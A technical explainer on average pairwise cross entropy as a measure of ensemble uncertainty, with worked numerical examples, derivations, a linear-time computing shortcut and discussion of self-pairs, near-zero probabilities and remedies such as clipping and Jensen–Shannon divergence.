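# Ensemble disagreement as an uncertainty measure: average pairwise cross entropy between model predictions

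## Entropy, cross entropy and model ensembles

Average pairwise cross entropy measures how uncertain a group of machine-learning models is about a particular input. The models have all learned the same task, and each assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The measure scores these predictions against each other in pairs and averages the scores. It is fairly high when the models are individually unsure, and it can be much higher when they are confident in contradictory predictions. Most papers call it expected pairwise cross-entropy, or EPCE. One common use is deciding which predictions a system can act on by itself and which should go to a person.

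Suppose a clinic runs a photograph of a mole through several classifiers. One gives melanoma a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.6, and the rest fall in between. A doctor has to decide whether to rely on these predictions or order a biopsy anyway. The classifiers' track record on other photographs helps a little, but for this photograph the doctor has only the predictions, which show how confident each one is and how well they agree.

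*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (Schweighofer, Aichberger et al., 2023) applies the same reasoning to an epidemic whose infection rate is not yet known. Many rates fit the early case counts. If models with those rates all forecast the same number of infections for a later date, the choice of model hardly matters for that forecast. If their forecasts diverge, no single model's forecast for that date should be trusted.

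### Surprisal, entropy and cross entropy

Four quantities, each defined from the one before, measure how sure the models are and how well they agree. The first is *surprisal*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave an outcome. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An outcome with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.105 nats, and one with probability 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.303 nats. Surprisal is zero for an outcome with probability 1 and infinite for one with probability 0.

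*Entropy* is the surprisal that a distribution p leads one to expect, on the assumption that outcomes really do follow p:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the outcomes y.

For two classes, entropy ranges from 0, when p puts all its probability on one class, to log 2 (about 0.693), when p is split evenly. Entropy can also be interpreted in terms of decisions, as *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) does, following earlier statistical work. Suppose a forecaster who believes p must report a distribution, and the loss is the surprisal of the outcome under that report. The forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting p, and that minimum is H(p). If the forecaster instead reports a single number and the loss is squared error, the minimum is the variance. Entropy is therefore the right measure of uncertainty for one kind of loss, and other losses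 require other measures. The expectation is also taken under the forecaster's own beliefs, which may be wrong, so a prediction can have almost no entropy and still be mistaken.

*Cross entropy* drops the assumption that the outcomes follow the distribution under test. Outcomes come from p, while the surprisals come from a second distribution q:

CE(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y).

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is the extra surprisal that results from using q where p was the right distribution: KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio into two terms and rearranging gives the identity on which everything later rests:

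CE(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p, q).

In words, the cross entropy between two predictions is the first one's own uncertainty plus a charge for the mismatch.

The clinic's two classifiers predict p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.6, 0.4), with the probability of melanoma first. The surprisals under q are 0.511 and 0.916 nats.

- CE(p, q) = 0.9 × 0.511 + 0.1 × 0.916 = 0.551
- H(p) = 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325
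- KL(p, q) = 0.551 − 0.325 = 0.226

Cross entropy depends on the order of the two distributions. When the outcomes are drawn from q, it is 0.984, the sum of an entropy of 0.673 and a divergence of 0.311. Most of that total comes from the term for a harmless mole. The cautious classifier gives this outcome a probability of 0.4 and the confident one gives it only 0.1, so a surprisal of 2.303 is weighted by 0.4.

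The cross entropy in this report is easy to confuse with the cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers. The loss is the surprisal of the true label, averaged over a dataset. (It is a cross entropy too, with p putting all its weight on the true label.) The quantity in this report is *pointwise*: it has a separate value at each input, and it needs no label because it uses one model's prediction in place of the label. Models with a low average loss over a dataset can still disagree strongly on a few inputs. In the epidemic example each date is an input, so the same group of models can be trustworthy for next week but not for next year. Other measures of disagreement are also pointwise. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025), for instance, defines its diversity metric for one data point at a time.

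### Ensembles and averages

An *ensemble* is a set of models for the same task, and each model is a *member*. In a deep ensemble, the members are neural networks, typically trained on the same data but from different random initial weights. Their predictions tend to be similar on inputs where the training data determine the answer and can differ more on other inputs, which is the reason for using several models.

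The *averaged prediction* is the arithmetic mean of the members' probabilities for each class, not of their votes or of the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. For the two classifiers above, it is (0.75, 0.25).

Bayesian statistics offers a reason for averaging. It starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible setting w of a model's parameters before any data arrive. After seeing data D, we multiply each prior probability by the probability that the model with those parameters gave to D, then rescale the results so that they sum to one. This gives the *posterior*, p(w | D), which measures how plausible each setting is given the data. A broad posterior means that many different models remain plausible. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) explains that under suitable conditions the posterior narrows around the best-fitting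 parameters as data accumulate, but that its validity depends on how well the prior and the assumed form of the model match reality. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a neural network with millions of weights.

*Bayesian model averaging* averages the predictions of every possible model, weighting each by its posterior probability. If the two classifiers were the only candidates, with posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the averaged probability of melanoma would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. Equal weights would give 0.75 again. Simeone and Romano describe how to approximate the Bayesian average with an ensemble of models drawn at random from the posterior. The plain average of their predictions approaches the Bayesian one as the number of draws grows. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights are not strictly draws from a posterior. The same measures can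 still be computed from them, as Malinin (2019) points out in *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning with application to Spoken Language Assessment*, though with either kind of ensemble it is hard to guarantee that the members will differ where they should.

### What the average leaves out

Compare two ensembles of two members each. In one, both members are undecided. In the other, each is 99% sure, of opposite answers.

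| | Both undecided | Confident and opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Members' predictions | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) |
| Averaged prediction | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Mean entropy of the members | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| KL divergence, one member to the other | 0 | 4.503 |
| Cross entropy, one member to the other | 0.693 | 4.559 |

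The averaged prediction and its entropy do not distinguish these cases, which call for different responses. If both members are undecided, the photograph may well lack the information needed for a diagnosis, which a sharper photograph or a biopsy might provide. If the members are opposed, at least one of them gives the true outcome a probability of 0.01, so something is badly wrong with a model, and more labelled examples of this kind of mole could expose the fault. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) illustrates the difference geometrically. With three classes, each member's prediction is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty in one class. Predictions clustered tightly in the middle can have the same average as predictions scattered across the corners.

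*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a machine whose single button lights either a red or a green signal. In the first case, the machine behaves like a fair coin, and the player knows this. In the second, it always lights the same colour, but the player doesn't yet know which. Before the first press, the averaged prediction is 50/50 in both cases. After one press, the player can predict every later press with certainty in the second case, but is no better at predicting the next one in the first.

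### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The usual terms for this contrast are *aleatoric* uncertainty, which authors attribute to chance in the outcomes, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which they attribute to not knowing the right model. In the standard decomposition, the mean entropy of the members counts as aleatoric and the rest of the total counts as epistemic. Bickford Smith and colleagues trace the popularity of these labels in machine learning to work by Yarin Gal, Alex Kendall and others in 2016 and 2017.

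The labels imply that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible and that epistemic uncertainty will shrink with more data, but this is disputed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that even a coin toss, the stock example of chance, stops being pure chance for someone with full information about the coin's physical state. Whether the toss's uncertainty is aleatoric therefore depends on what the model of the toss includes.

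In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider a learner that has narrowed its options to two models, each certain of a different answer. Researchers who equate epistemic uncertainty with disagreement between models say it is at its maximum here. Others measure it by how many models remain plausible, so they say it is close to zero, since only two are left. Schweighofer and colleagues argue for the maximum because a user cares how much the predictions differ, not how many models could have produced them. That seems right for someone who has to act on a prediction, but it is more a choice about what the measure is for than a discovery about uncertainty.

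Bickford Smith and colleagues object that two words are doing the work of many quantities. Authors have used "aleatoric" for the noise in the training data, for the noise in the test data, for the uncertainty that would survive infinite data, and for the mean entropy of the members today. In general these differ, and the last can be a poor estimate of the one before it. Kirchhof and colleagues add an empirical worry: in experiments across a wide range of methods, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice they were close to being one signal. (Poor estimation could explain some of that, as they acknowledge.)

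*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that more training data cannot always reduce the uncertainty that the standard formula classes as epistemic. It constructs a noiseless problem in which a hidden binary variable fixes the outcome. No amount of training data from the deployment distribution reveals that variable, but a single observation of a different kind does. The formula classes all of the uncertainty in this problem as epistemic. Defenders of the split answer, as *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) summarises, that "reducible" only ever meant reducible relative to a stated set-up, such as more data, extra input features or a richer class of models. On that definition, "epistemic" on its own no longer indicates what to do about the uncertainty. The choice of terms does not affect the numbers in the table, including the opposed members' mean entropy of 0.056.

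### Where the score came from

Measuring disagreement began as a way to reduce the labelling needed in *active learning*, where an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label next. In 1992, *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky) proposed training an even number of models on the same data and requesting the label of an input that splits their predictions exactly in half. In two noise-free toy problems, the error fell exponentially with the number of examples chosen this way, compared with an inverse power law for examples chosen at random.

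Voting, however, ignores each model's confidence. Two models that give 51% probability to different answers count as disagreeing just as much as two that are certain of different answers. *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification* (McCallum and Nigam, 1998) instead used the predicted probabilities, measuring disagreement as the mean KL divergence from each member's prediction to the averaged prediction. Its improved active learning method needed less than two-thirds as many labelled examples as earlier committee methods.

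Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derived the same quantity from a Bayesian argument. They looked for the input whose label would be most informative about the model's parameters, and showed that the expected information gain is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the mean entropy of the members' predictions. This is the *mutual information* between label and parameters. In the table it is 0 for the undecided pair and 0.637 for the opposed pair, so it favours inputs on which confident models disagree over inputs that are merely noisy. On an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points along the class boundary, choosing inputs by mutual information worked well, while committee voting did poorly.

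Both of those scores compare the members with their average. Malinin's 2019 thesis also compares them with one another, using the mean KL divergence over pairs of models. He writes this divergence as a term labeled "Total Uncertainty" minus the mean entropy of the members, and that term is the pairwise cross entropy. He mainly wanted the divergence, as a measure of how diverse an ensemble is. Four years later, Schweighofer and colleagues focused on the total itself. In their paper on adversarial models, they score one chosen model against all the plausible alternatives. In their paper with the button machine, they also average over the choice of model, and they propose the result as a replacement for the entropy of the averaged prediction. They argue that the older measure treats the averaged prediction as if it came from the true model, when there may be no plausible model that makes that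 prediction. For example, the opposed pair in the table averages to an even split, though neither member predicts anything close to that.

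## Computing the average pairwise cross entropy

Take an ensemble of M members and a single input, and call member i's prediction p_i. The average pairwise cross entropy at that input is

score = (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j CE(p_i, p_j),

where i and j each run over all M members. In each pair, member i supplies the outcomes and member j supplies the surprisals. The sum has M² terms because it contains every pair of different members in both orders, and also pairs each member with itself.

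Authors disagree about which argument of the cross entropy belongs to the model that makes the prediction. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) puts that model first and a stand-in for the unknown true model second, while several authors it cites do the reverse. The full double average includes both orders of each pair, so it gives the same number under either convention.

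The identity CE(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p, q) holds for every pair, so it also holds for the average. The entropy term depends only on i, and averaging it over j changes nothing. This leaves

score = (1/M) Σ_i H(p_i) + (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j KL(p_i, p_j).

The left-hand term is the mean entropy of the members' predictions. The right-hand term is the expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL), which is zero only when all members make the same prediction.

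### Three worked inputs

Three inputs to a two-member ensemble show how the two parts combine. On input A, both members are undecided. On input B, they are fairly confident in opposite predictions. Input C is the clinic's mole.

| | Input A | Input B | Input C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) |
| Mean member entropy | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.499 |
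| Pairwise KL divergence | 0 | 0.879 | 0.134 |
| **Score** | **0.693** | **1.204** | **0.633** |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.562 |

At input B, the cross entropy from a member to itself is its entropy, 0.325. The cross entropy from one member to the other is 0.9 × 2.303 + 0.1 × 0.105 = 2.083. There are two pairs of each kind, so the average is 1.204. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the same at A and B, but the score is almost twice as high at B as at A.

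The score for input C is 0.633, the average of four numbers from the clinic example: entropies of 0.325 and 0.673 for the self-pairs, and cross entropies of 0.551 and 0.984 for the mixed pairs. This is lower than the score at A, even though the members disagree at C and agree perfectly at A. The score measures total uncertainty, which can easily be higher for two members with near-even predictions than for two that favor the same outcome with different confidence. The pairwise KL divergence is the better score for finding disagreement alone, and it ranks C above A.

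The formula weights all members equally. If their posterior probabilities w_i are unequal, each pair gets the weight w_i w_j instead of 1/M², because the general definition draws the two models in a pair independently from the posterior. With the earlier weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the clinic's classifiers, the score at C falls from 0.633 to 0.481 because the more confident classifier gets more weight.

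### A shortcut that avoids the pairs

Nobody has to compute the M² cross entropies one by one. Written out in full, the score is

score = −(1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_y p_i(y) log p_j(y).

For a given class y, the probability p_i(y) involves only member i, and the logarithm log p_j(y) involves only member j. Summing such products over all combinations of i and j gives the same result as summing each factor separately and multiplying the two sums. Therefore

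score = −Σ_y p̄(y) L(y),

where p̄(y) is the averaged prediction for class y and L(y) is the average of the members' log probabilities for that class. In words, the score is minus the sum, over classes, of the averaged probability times the mean log probability.

At input C, the averaged prediction is (0.75, 0.25). The mean log probabilities are −0.308 for melanoma and −1.609 for a harmless mole. The score is 0.75 × 0.308 + 0.25 × 1.609 = 0.633, as before.

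Cross entropy is linear in its first argument. Schweighofer and colleagues use this property to show that scoring the averaged prediction against each member gives the same total as scoring every member against every other.

The shortcut also makes the score easier to interpret, because the mean log probability is the logarithm of a geometric mean. The score is therefore the cross entropy from the members' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean, whose entries usually add up to a little less than one. For the harmless mole, the members' probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 have an arithmetic mean of 0.25 and a geometric mean of 0.2. The two means are equal when the members agree. A single tiny probability greatly lowers the geometric mean but barely changes the arithmetic mean, which causes the numerical problems discussed below.

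With C classes, the shortcut takes a number of operations proportional to M × C. The literature usually gives a higher figure. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) give M² × C for both the pairwise cross entropy and the pairwise KL divergence, and say that this becomes prohibitive for large ensembles with many classes. In *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026) present a different measure, partly to reduce the computation from quadratic to linear in the size of the ensemble. But only the pair-by-pair calculation takes quadratic time. The shortcut computes the score in linear time, and subtracting the mean member entropy, which also takes linear time, gives the pairwise KL divergence. A variance-based measure may have other merits, but it has no speed advantage over these two.

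The shortcut saves little time for an ensemble of five or ten networks, because running the networks takes far longer than comparing their outputs. It matters when members take little compute to produce. In their 2023 paper on the pairwise score, Schweighofer and colleagues sampled 2,000 versions of a network's last layer and applied them to images from 1,000 classes. Comparing every pair would take four billion multiplications per image, while the shortcut processes only two million probabilities.

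The shortcut also works when the predicting models differ from the models that stand in for the truth. A team might choose the predicting models for accuracy and the stand-ins for variety. The score is then minus the sum of the predictors' averaged probability times the stand-ins' mean log probability. *uncertainty_measures.py*, the code released with the 2024 paper, allows for two such sets. When the sets are identical, the code computes the score in linear time by adding the mutual information and the reverse mutual information to the mean member entropy. When they differ, it builds an array containing every pair. This step is unnecessary because the code computes the same number a few lines earlier, as the total for the averaged prediction.

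### The algorithm

For one input, a classifier network produces a raw score, called a *logit*, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Log-softmax returns the logarithms of those probabilities directly.

```
# logits: M rows (members) by C columns (classes), for one input
logp         = log_softmax(logits, across classes)
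p            = exp(logp)
mean_p       = mean of p over members         # C numbers
mean_logp    = mean of logp over members      # C numbers

score        = -sum(mean_p * mean_logp)       # all M*M pairs
mean_entropy = mean over members of -sum(p * logp)
disagreement = max(score - mean_entropy, 0)   # pairwise KL divergence

# the same score without self-pairs (needs M > 1)
score_no_self = mean_entropy + disagreement * M / (M - 1)
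```

Starting from log-softmax avoids a rounding problem. Computing a probability first and then taking its logarithm gives minus infinity if the probability is small enough to round to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the true logarithm is below about −104. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is common on graphics processors, the limit is only about −17, so two logits 20 apart are enough to cause the problem. Log-softmax returns −20 in that case, and the score stays finite.

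The `max` in the disagreement line corrects for another rounding effect. When members agree almost perfectly, the score and the mean member entropy are nearly equal, so rounding can make their computed difference slightly negative, even though a KL divergence is never negative. The released code applies the same correction.

Some software rules out a class by setting its logit to minus infinity. If every ensemble member rules it out, the program multiplies zero by minus infinity and returns an invalid number, so it should skip that class. If only some members rule it out, the score is infinite, and skipping the class would hide that.

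Inputs A, B and C are convenient tests for an implementation. Given the logarithms of their probabilities as logits, it should return 0.693, 1.204 and 0.633.

### Pairs of a member with itself

The KL divergence between a member's prediction and itself is zero, so the M² formula includes M zeros from self-pairs in its average. Some authors leave these out and divide by M(M − 1), the number of ordered pairs of different members.

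Leaving them out doesn't affect the mean member entropy, because each member still supplies the outcomes equally often. The sum of the KL divergences also stays the same, but it now has a smaller divisor, so the disagreement part grows by a factor of M/(M − 1). In other words,

score without self-pairs = score + (pairwise KL divergence over all pairs)/(M − 1).

Excluding the pairs that match a member with itself doubles the disagreement part of the score for two members and raises it by 25% for five, 11% for ten and 1% for a hundred. At input B, the score rises from 1.204 to 2.083.

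When every input has the same number of members, including self-pairs multiplies the disagreement part by the same factor for every input, so it can change how the total ranks the inputs but not how the disagreement part does. With self-pairs, input C scores 0.633, below input A's 0.693. Without them, C scores 0.768 and A still scores 0.693. A clinic that sends the highest-scoring photographs to a doctor would therefore choose differently under the two conventions, at least with an ensemble this small.

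#### Which version estimates an unlimited ensemble

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) defines the pairwise KL divergence as an expectation over two independent draws from a distribution of models. The pairwise cross entropy has the same form. If the ensemble members are independent draws from that distribution, the average over pairs of different members is an unbiased estimate of this expectation for any ensemble of two or more. Pairing a member with itself does not give two independent draws, so including these pairs makes the disagreement part of the average too low by an expected fraction of 1/M, which is half with two members and a fifth with five.

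The machine with the red and green lights gives a case that can be solved exactly. Let every probability of green between 0 and 1 be equally plausible. The average probability is one half for each colour, and the average of log θ over that range is −1, so the shortcut gives a score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 nat. Half of this is mean member entropy and half is disagreement. For ensembles drawn at random from this posterior, the two versions have these average scores:

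| Members | With self-pairs | Without self-pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"On average" here means over many ensembles. A particular pair of models can give a value far from 1, and dropping the self-pairs scales up both the expected value of the disagreement part and its random variation. The result also requires independent members. If a training method deliberately pushes members apart or takes them all from a single training run, neither version correctly estimates the value for an unlimited number of members.

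The self-pairs belong in the sum when the ensemble is the whole population of models. For example, if a company runs five models and picks one at random for each request, two independent picks land on the same model one time in five, and the M² formula gives the population's score exactly. The networks in a deep ensemble are only a sample of what training could have produced, so the version without self-pairs is the better estimate. It is also safer for comparing ensembles of different sizes, because the version with self-pairs rises with M even when nothing about the models has changed.

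#### What papers use

Papers differ on whether to include self-pairs in the average, even within one research group. Gillis and Trappenberg average over all M² pairs, while Gillis and colleagues exclude self-pairs and divide by M(M − 1). *LoMETab* (2026), a paper on ensembles for tabular data, averages the KL divergence in both directions over each distinct pair, which amounts to excluding self-pairs. It also averages over all test examples, so its result measures an ensemble's diversity on a dataset rather than the uncertainty at one input.

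The formula in the 2024 paper by Schweighofer and colleagues divides by M(M − 1) but sums over all pairs, including self-pairs. The extra terms are zero for the KL divergence but not for the cross entropy. Taken literally, the formula gives input A a score of 1.386, twice the maximum entropy for two classes, even though the members agree completely. The sum presumably should have skipped the self-pairs. The released code includes them and averages over all M² pairs, so its results differ from both the printed formula and the one probably intended.

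A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports which pairs were used and how many members the ensemble had. If the paper also reports the mean member entropy, a reader can convert one version into the other.

### Probabilities near zero

The score has no upper limit because surprisal has none. Suppose one member predicts (0.5, 0.5) and the other predicts (1 − e, e), where e is small. The two values of e below make the second member 99.9% and 99.9999% confident in the first class.

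| | e = 0.001 | e = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged prediction | (0.750, 0.251) | (0.750, 0.250) |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Mean member entropy | 0.351 | 0.347 |
| Pairwise KL divergence | 0.862 | 1.727 |
| Score | 1.21 | 2.07 |

The averaged prediction barely changes, but the disagreement part doubles. Each further tenfold reduction in e adds about 0.29 nats to the score, with no upper bound. This growth comes from the second class's term in the shortcut. The averaged probability of that class stays near 0.25 because the undecided member still gives it 0.5, and this weight multiplies a mean log probability that falls without limit as e shrinks.

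A tiny probability does little harm if all members share it. When every member gives a class a probability of one in a million, that class adds only about 0.00001 nats. The problem arises only when one member treats a class as nearly impossible while another gives it appreciable weight. One such class among a thousand can be enough. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that one such class can dominate the disagreement part and blur the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, especially on unfamiliar inputs, where members extrapolate differently. They argue this from the structure of the measure, not from experiments.

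The score is infinite if one member assigns zero probability to a class that another member considers possible. Suppose one member predicts (1/2, 1/2, 0) and the other predicts (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If outcomes are drawn from the first member's prediction, the cross entropy is 1.099. If they are drawn from the second's, the third class occurs a third of the time, and its surprisal under the first member is infinite, so the average is infinite too. A softmax network with finite logits produces an exact zero only by rounding, but a decision tree that uses raw class frequencies produces one whenever a leaf contains no training examples of some class.

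For the machine that always lights one colour, the disagreement part is infinite before the first press. Schweighofer and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour rather than a fault, because one plausible model gives zero probability to an outcome that another gives probability one. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* makes a related point that the KL divergence from a model to reality becomes infinite when the model gives positive probability to an outcome that cannot happen, so it penalizes confident belief in unsupported outcomes.

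The argument is convincing when a zero means that an outcome is impossible, but much weaker for the small probabilities that networks produce. Ten thousand training photographs provide no direct evidence for distinguishing a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion event, yet that difference can change a network's score by almost a nat. The exact values of such small probabilities often reflect how large the logits grew during training more than anything the data support.

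Averaging the predictions of all M members gives each class at least 1/M of the probability that any one member gives it, so the KL divergence from a member to the average cannot exceed log M. Schweighofer and colleagues note that, among the stand-ins for the true model they consider, only the averaged prediction guarantees a finite result.

### Clipping, smoothing and the Jensen–Shannon divergence

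Three common remedies keep the score finite, and each alters it in a different way.

*Clipping* sets a floor under the probabilities inside the logarithm. With a floor of 0.0001, no surprisal can exceed 9.21 nats. Probabilities below the floor all get this same surprisal, and the rest are unchanged. The floor determines how much a total contradiction between models adds to the score, so it needs to be chosen deliberately. The released code similarly adds 10⁻¹⁰ inside each logarithm. This prevents an infinite result, but the score can still be large because a probability of zero has a surprisal of 23 nats. In the example with three classes, the same predictions give a score of 2.76 with the code's constant, 1.99 with 10⁻⁶ and 3.14 with 10⁻¹².

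*Smoothing* mixes each member's prediction with a uniform distribution over the C classes. At a strength of 1%, every probability p(y) becomes 0.99 p(y) + 0.01/C. The results are still proper distributions, so the split into entropy and KL divergence remains exact. But smoothing changes every prediction that was not already uniform, including those with no small probabilities. It also adds entropy to confident members. The entropy of a member that was certain of its answer rises from zero to 0.031 nats with two classes and to 0.125 nats with a thousand. Smoothing at 1% therefore has a larger effect when there are many classes, even though the minimum probability it gives each class is lower.

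The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* replaces the KL divergence altogether. It compares both predictions with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m).

It is symmetric, and it never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats. (Gillis and Trappenberg use base-2 logarithms, which makes the limit 1 bit.) The *pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence* is its average over all M² pairs:

(1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j JS(p_i, p_j).

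For two members, JS(p, q) equals the mutual information, which is also the diversity metric in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*. Including self-pairs in the average halves this value. The average pairwise JS replaces only the disagreement part of the score. Adding it to the mean member entropy gives a bounded total, but this total is no longer an average cross entropy.

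The next table applies each remedy to the examples above, always with self-pairs included.

| Treatment | e = 0.001 | e = 0.000001 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 | 2.07 | infinite |
| 10⁻¹⁰ added inside the logarithm | 1.21 | 2.07 | 2.76 |
| Clipping at 0.0001 | 1.21 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| Smoothing of 1% | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.32 |
| Mean member entropy plus pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.96 |

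The choice can reverse a ranking. Without treatment, or with only the tiny constant, the three-class example ranks as the most uncertain because of its zero. It still ranks highest in the last row, but mostly because of member entropy, as the pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence contributes only 0.07 of its 0.96. Ranked by disagreement alone, it comes last, since the divergence is about 0.11 in each of the other two examples. The members disagree about half of the probability in those examples, compared with a third in the three-class example.

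Because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, it barely distinguishes between strong contradictions. If two ensemble members confidently disagree and their confidence rises from 99% to 99.9%, the KL divergence from one to the other rises from 4.50 to 6.89, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only from 0.64 to 0.69. This insensitivity is acceptable for raising an alarm but less so for deciding which of many alarms to investigate first. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the Jensen–Shannon divergence as less sensitive than the KL divergence and more stable, but do not claim that it detects unfamiliar inputs better.

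It is also slower to compute. Each pair has its own midpoint inside a logarithm, so the sum does not separate into one factor for member i and another for member j, and computing it does take the quoted M² × C operations. Symmetry halves the work, and an ensemble of ten needs only 45 comparisons per input, but the 2,000 sampled layers mentioned earlier would need about two million.

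## How the score differs from Bayesian model averaging

A system that averages its members' predictions usually measures its uncertainty by the entropy of the average. Both that entropy and the pairwise cross entropy equal the mean member entropy plus a term for disagreement, which is larger in the pairwise score. Its proponents say the larger term corrects a mistake in the older measure, but the pairwise score can also be seen as the right total for a different kind of forecaster.

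### Reverse mutual information

Cross entropy is linear in its first argument, so the entropy of the averaged prediction p̄ splits into an average over members:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_i CE(p_i, p̄) = (1/M) Σ_i H(p_i) + (1/M) Σ_i KL(p_i, p̄).

The last term is the mutual information. For the pairwise score, the same property gives

score = (1/M) Σ_j CE(p̄, p_j) = H(p̄) + (1/M) Σ_j KL(p̄, p_j).

The new term on the right is the *reverse mutual information*. It makes the same comparisons as the mutual information, between each member and the average, but with the arguments of the KL divergence swapped. Combining the two lines gives

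score = mean member entropy + mutual information + reverse mutual information.

The pairwise KL divergence is therefore the sum of the two kinds of mutual information. For the three inputs used earlier, the terms are:

| | Input A | Input B | Input C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | (0.5, 0.5) twice | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) |
| Mean member entropy | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.499 |
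| Mutual information | 0 | 0.368 | 0.063 |
| **Entropy of the averaged prediction** | **0.693** | **0.693** | **0.562** |
| Reverse mutual information | 0 | 0.511 | 0.071 |
| **Pairwise cross entropy** | **0.693** | **1.204** | **0.633** |

At input B, the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5). The divergence from a member to the average is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368. The divergence from the average to a member is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511. These identities hold only for the version of the score that includes self-pairs.

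Reverse mutual information is never negative, so the pairwise score is never below the entropy of the average, and the two are equal only when all members agree. When members differ slightly, the two kinds of mutual information are nearly equal, because KL divergence is almost symmetric for similar distributions. The pairwise score then adds about twice as much for disagreement as the standard total does. Input C is close to this case.

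Mutual information and reverse mutual information diverge when one member gives an outcome a tiny probability and another does not. For two members that predict (0.5, 0.5) and (1 − e, e), reducing e from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises the mutual information only from 0.212 to 0.216, but it raises the reverse mutual information from 0.649 to 1.511.

### The case against the averaged prediction

In their 2023 paper on the pairwise score, Schweighofer and colleagues present the extra term, the reverse mutual information, as a correction. They argue that epistemic uncertainty would ideally be the KL divergence from the prediction of the model in use to that of the true model, the one that generated the data. The true model is unknown, and they object that the mutual information uses the averaged prediction in its place. The pairwise KL divergence instead uses every plausible model in place of the true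 one, weighted by its posterior probability. In their view, the reverse mutual information accounts for exactly the mismatch that the mutual information ignores.

They illustrate the difference with three sets of beliefs about the machine with red and green lights. All three have the same total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by the standard measures, but not by the pairwise ones. Two simple beliefs are enough to show this. One is the earlier belief that every probability of green is equally plausible. The other is that the probability is either 80% or 20%, with both equally plausible.

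| | Any probability of green | 80% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean member entropy | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Mutual information | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Reverse mutual information | 0.307 | 0.223 |
| Pairwise cross entropy | 1.000 | 0.916 |

The standard measures agree to three decimals. The pairwise score is higher for the first belief because that belief includes models that give one of the colours a probability near zero.

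Gillis and Trappenberg say the assumption about the average fails for finite ensembles, but adding more models does not fix the problem. When the machine always lights the same colour and the player does not know which, the average stays at 50/50 however many models the player consults.

The mismatch matters in practice when someone predicts several outcomes together. For a single press of that machine, 50/50 is the right forecast. But treating it as a model of the machine and applying it independently to two presses gives red followed by green a probability of one quarter, even though every plausible model gives that sequence zero probability. The correct method averages the models' probabilities for whole sequences, which gives one half to two reds and one half to two greens. *Evaluating model ensembles*, a technical note, describes a similar failure with numerical predictions. The ensemble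 members combine well at each of two inputs taken separately, but together they imply a negative correlation between the two labels that may not exist.

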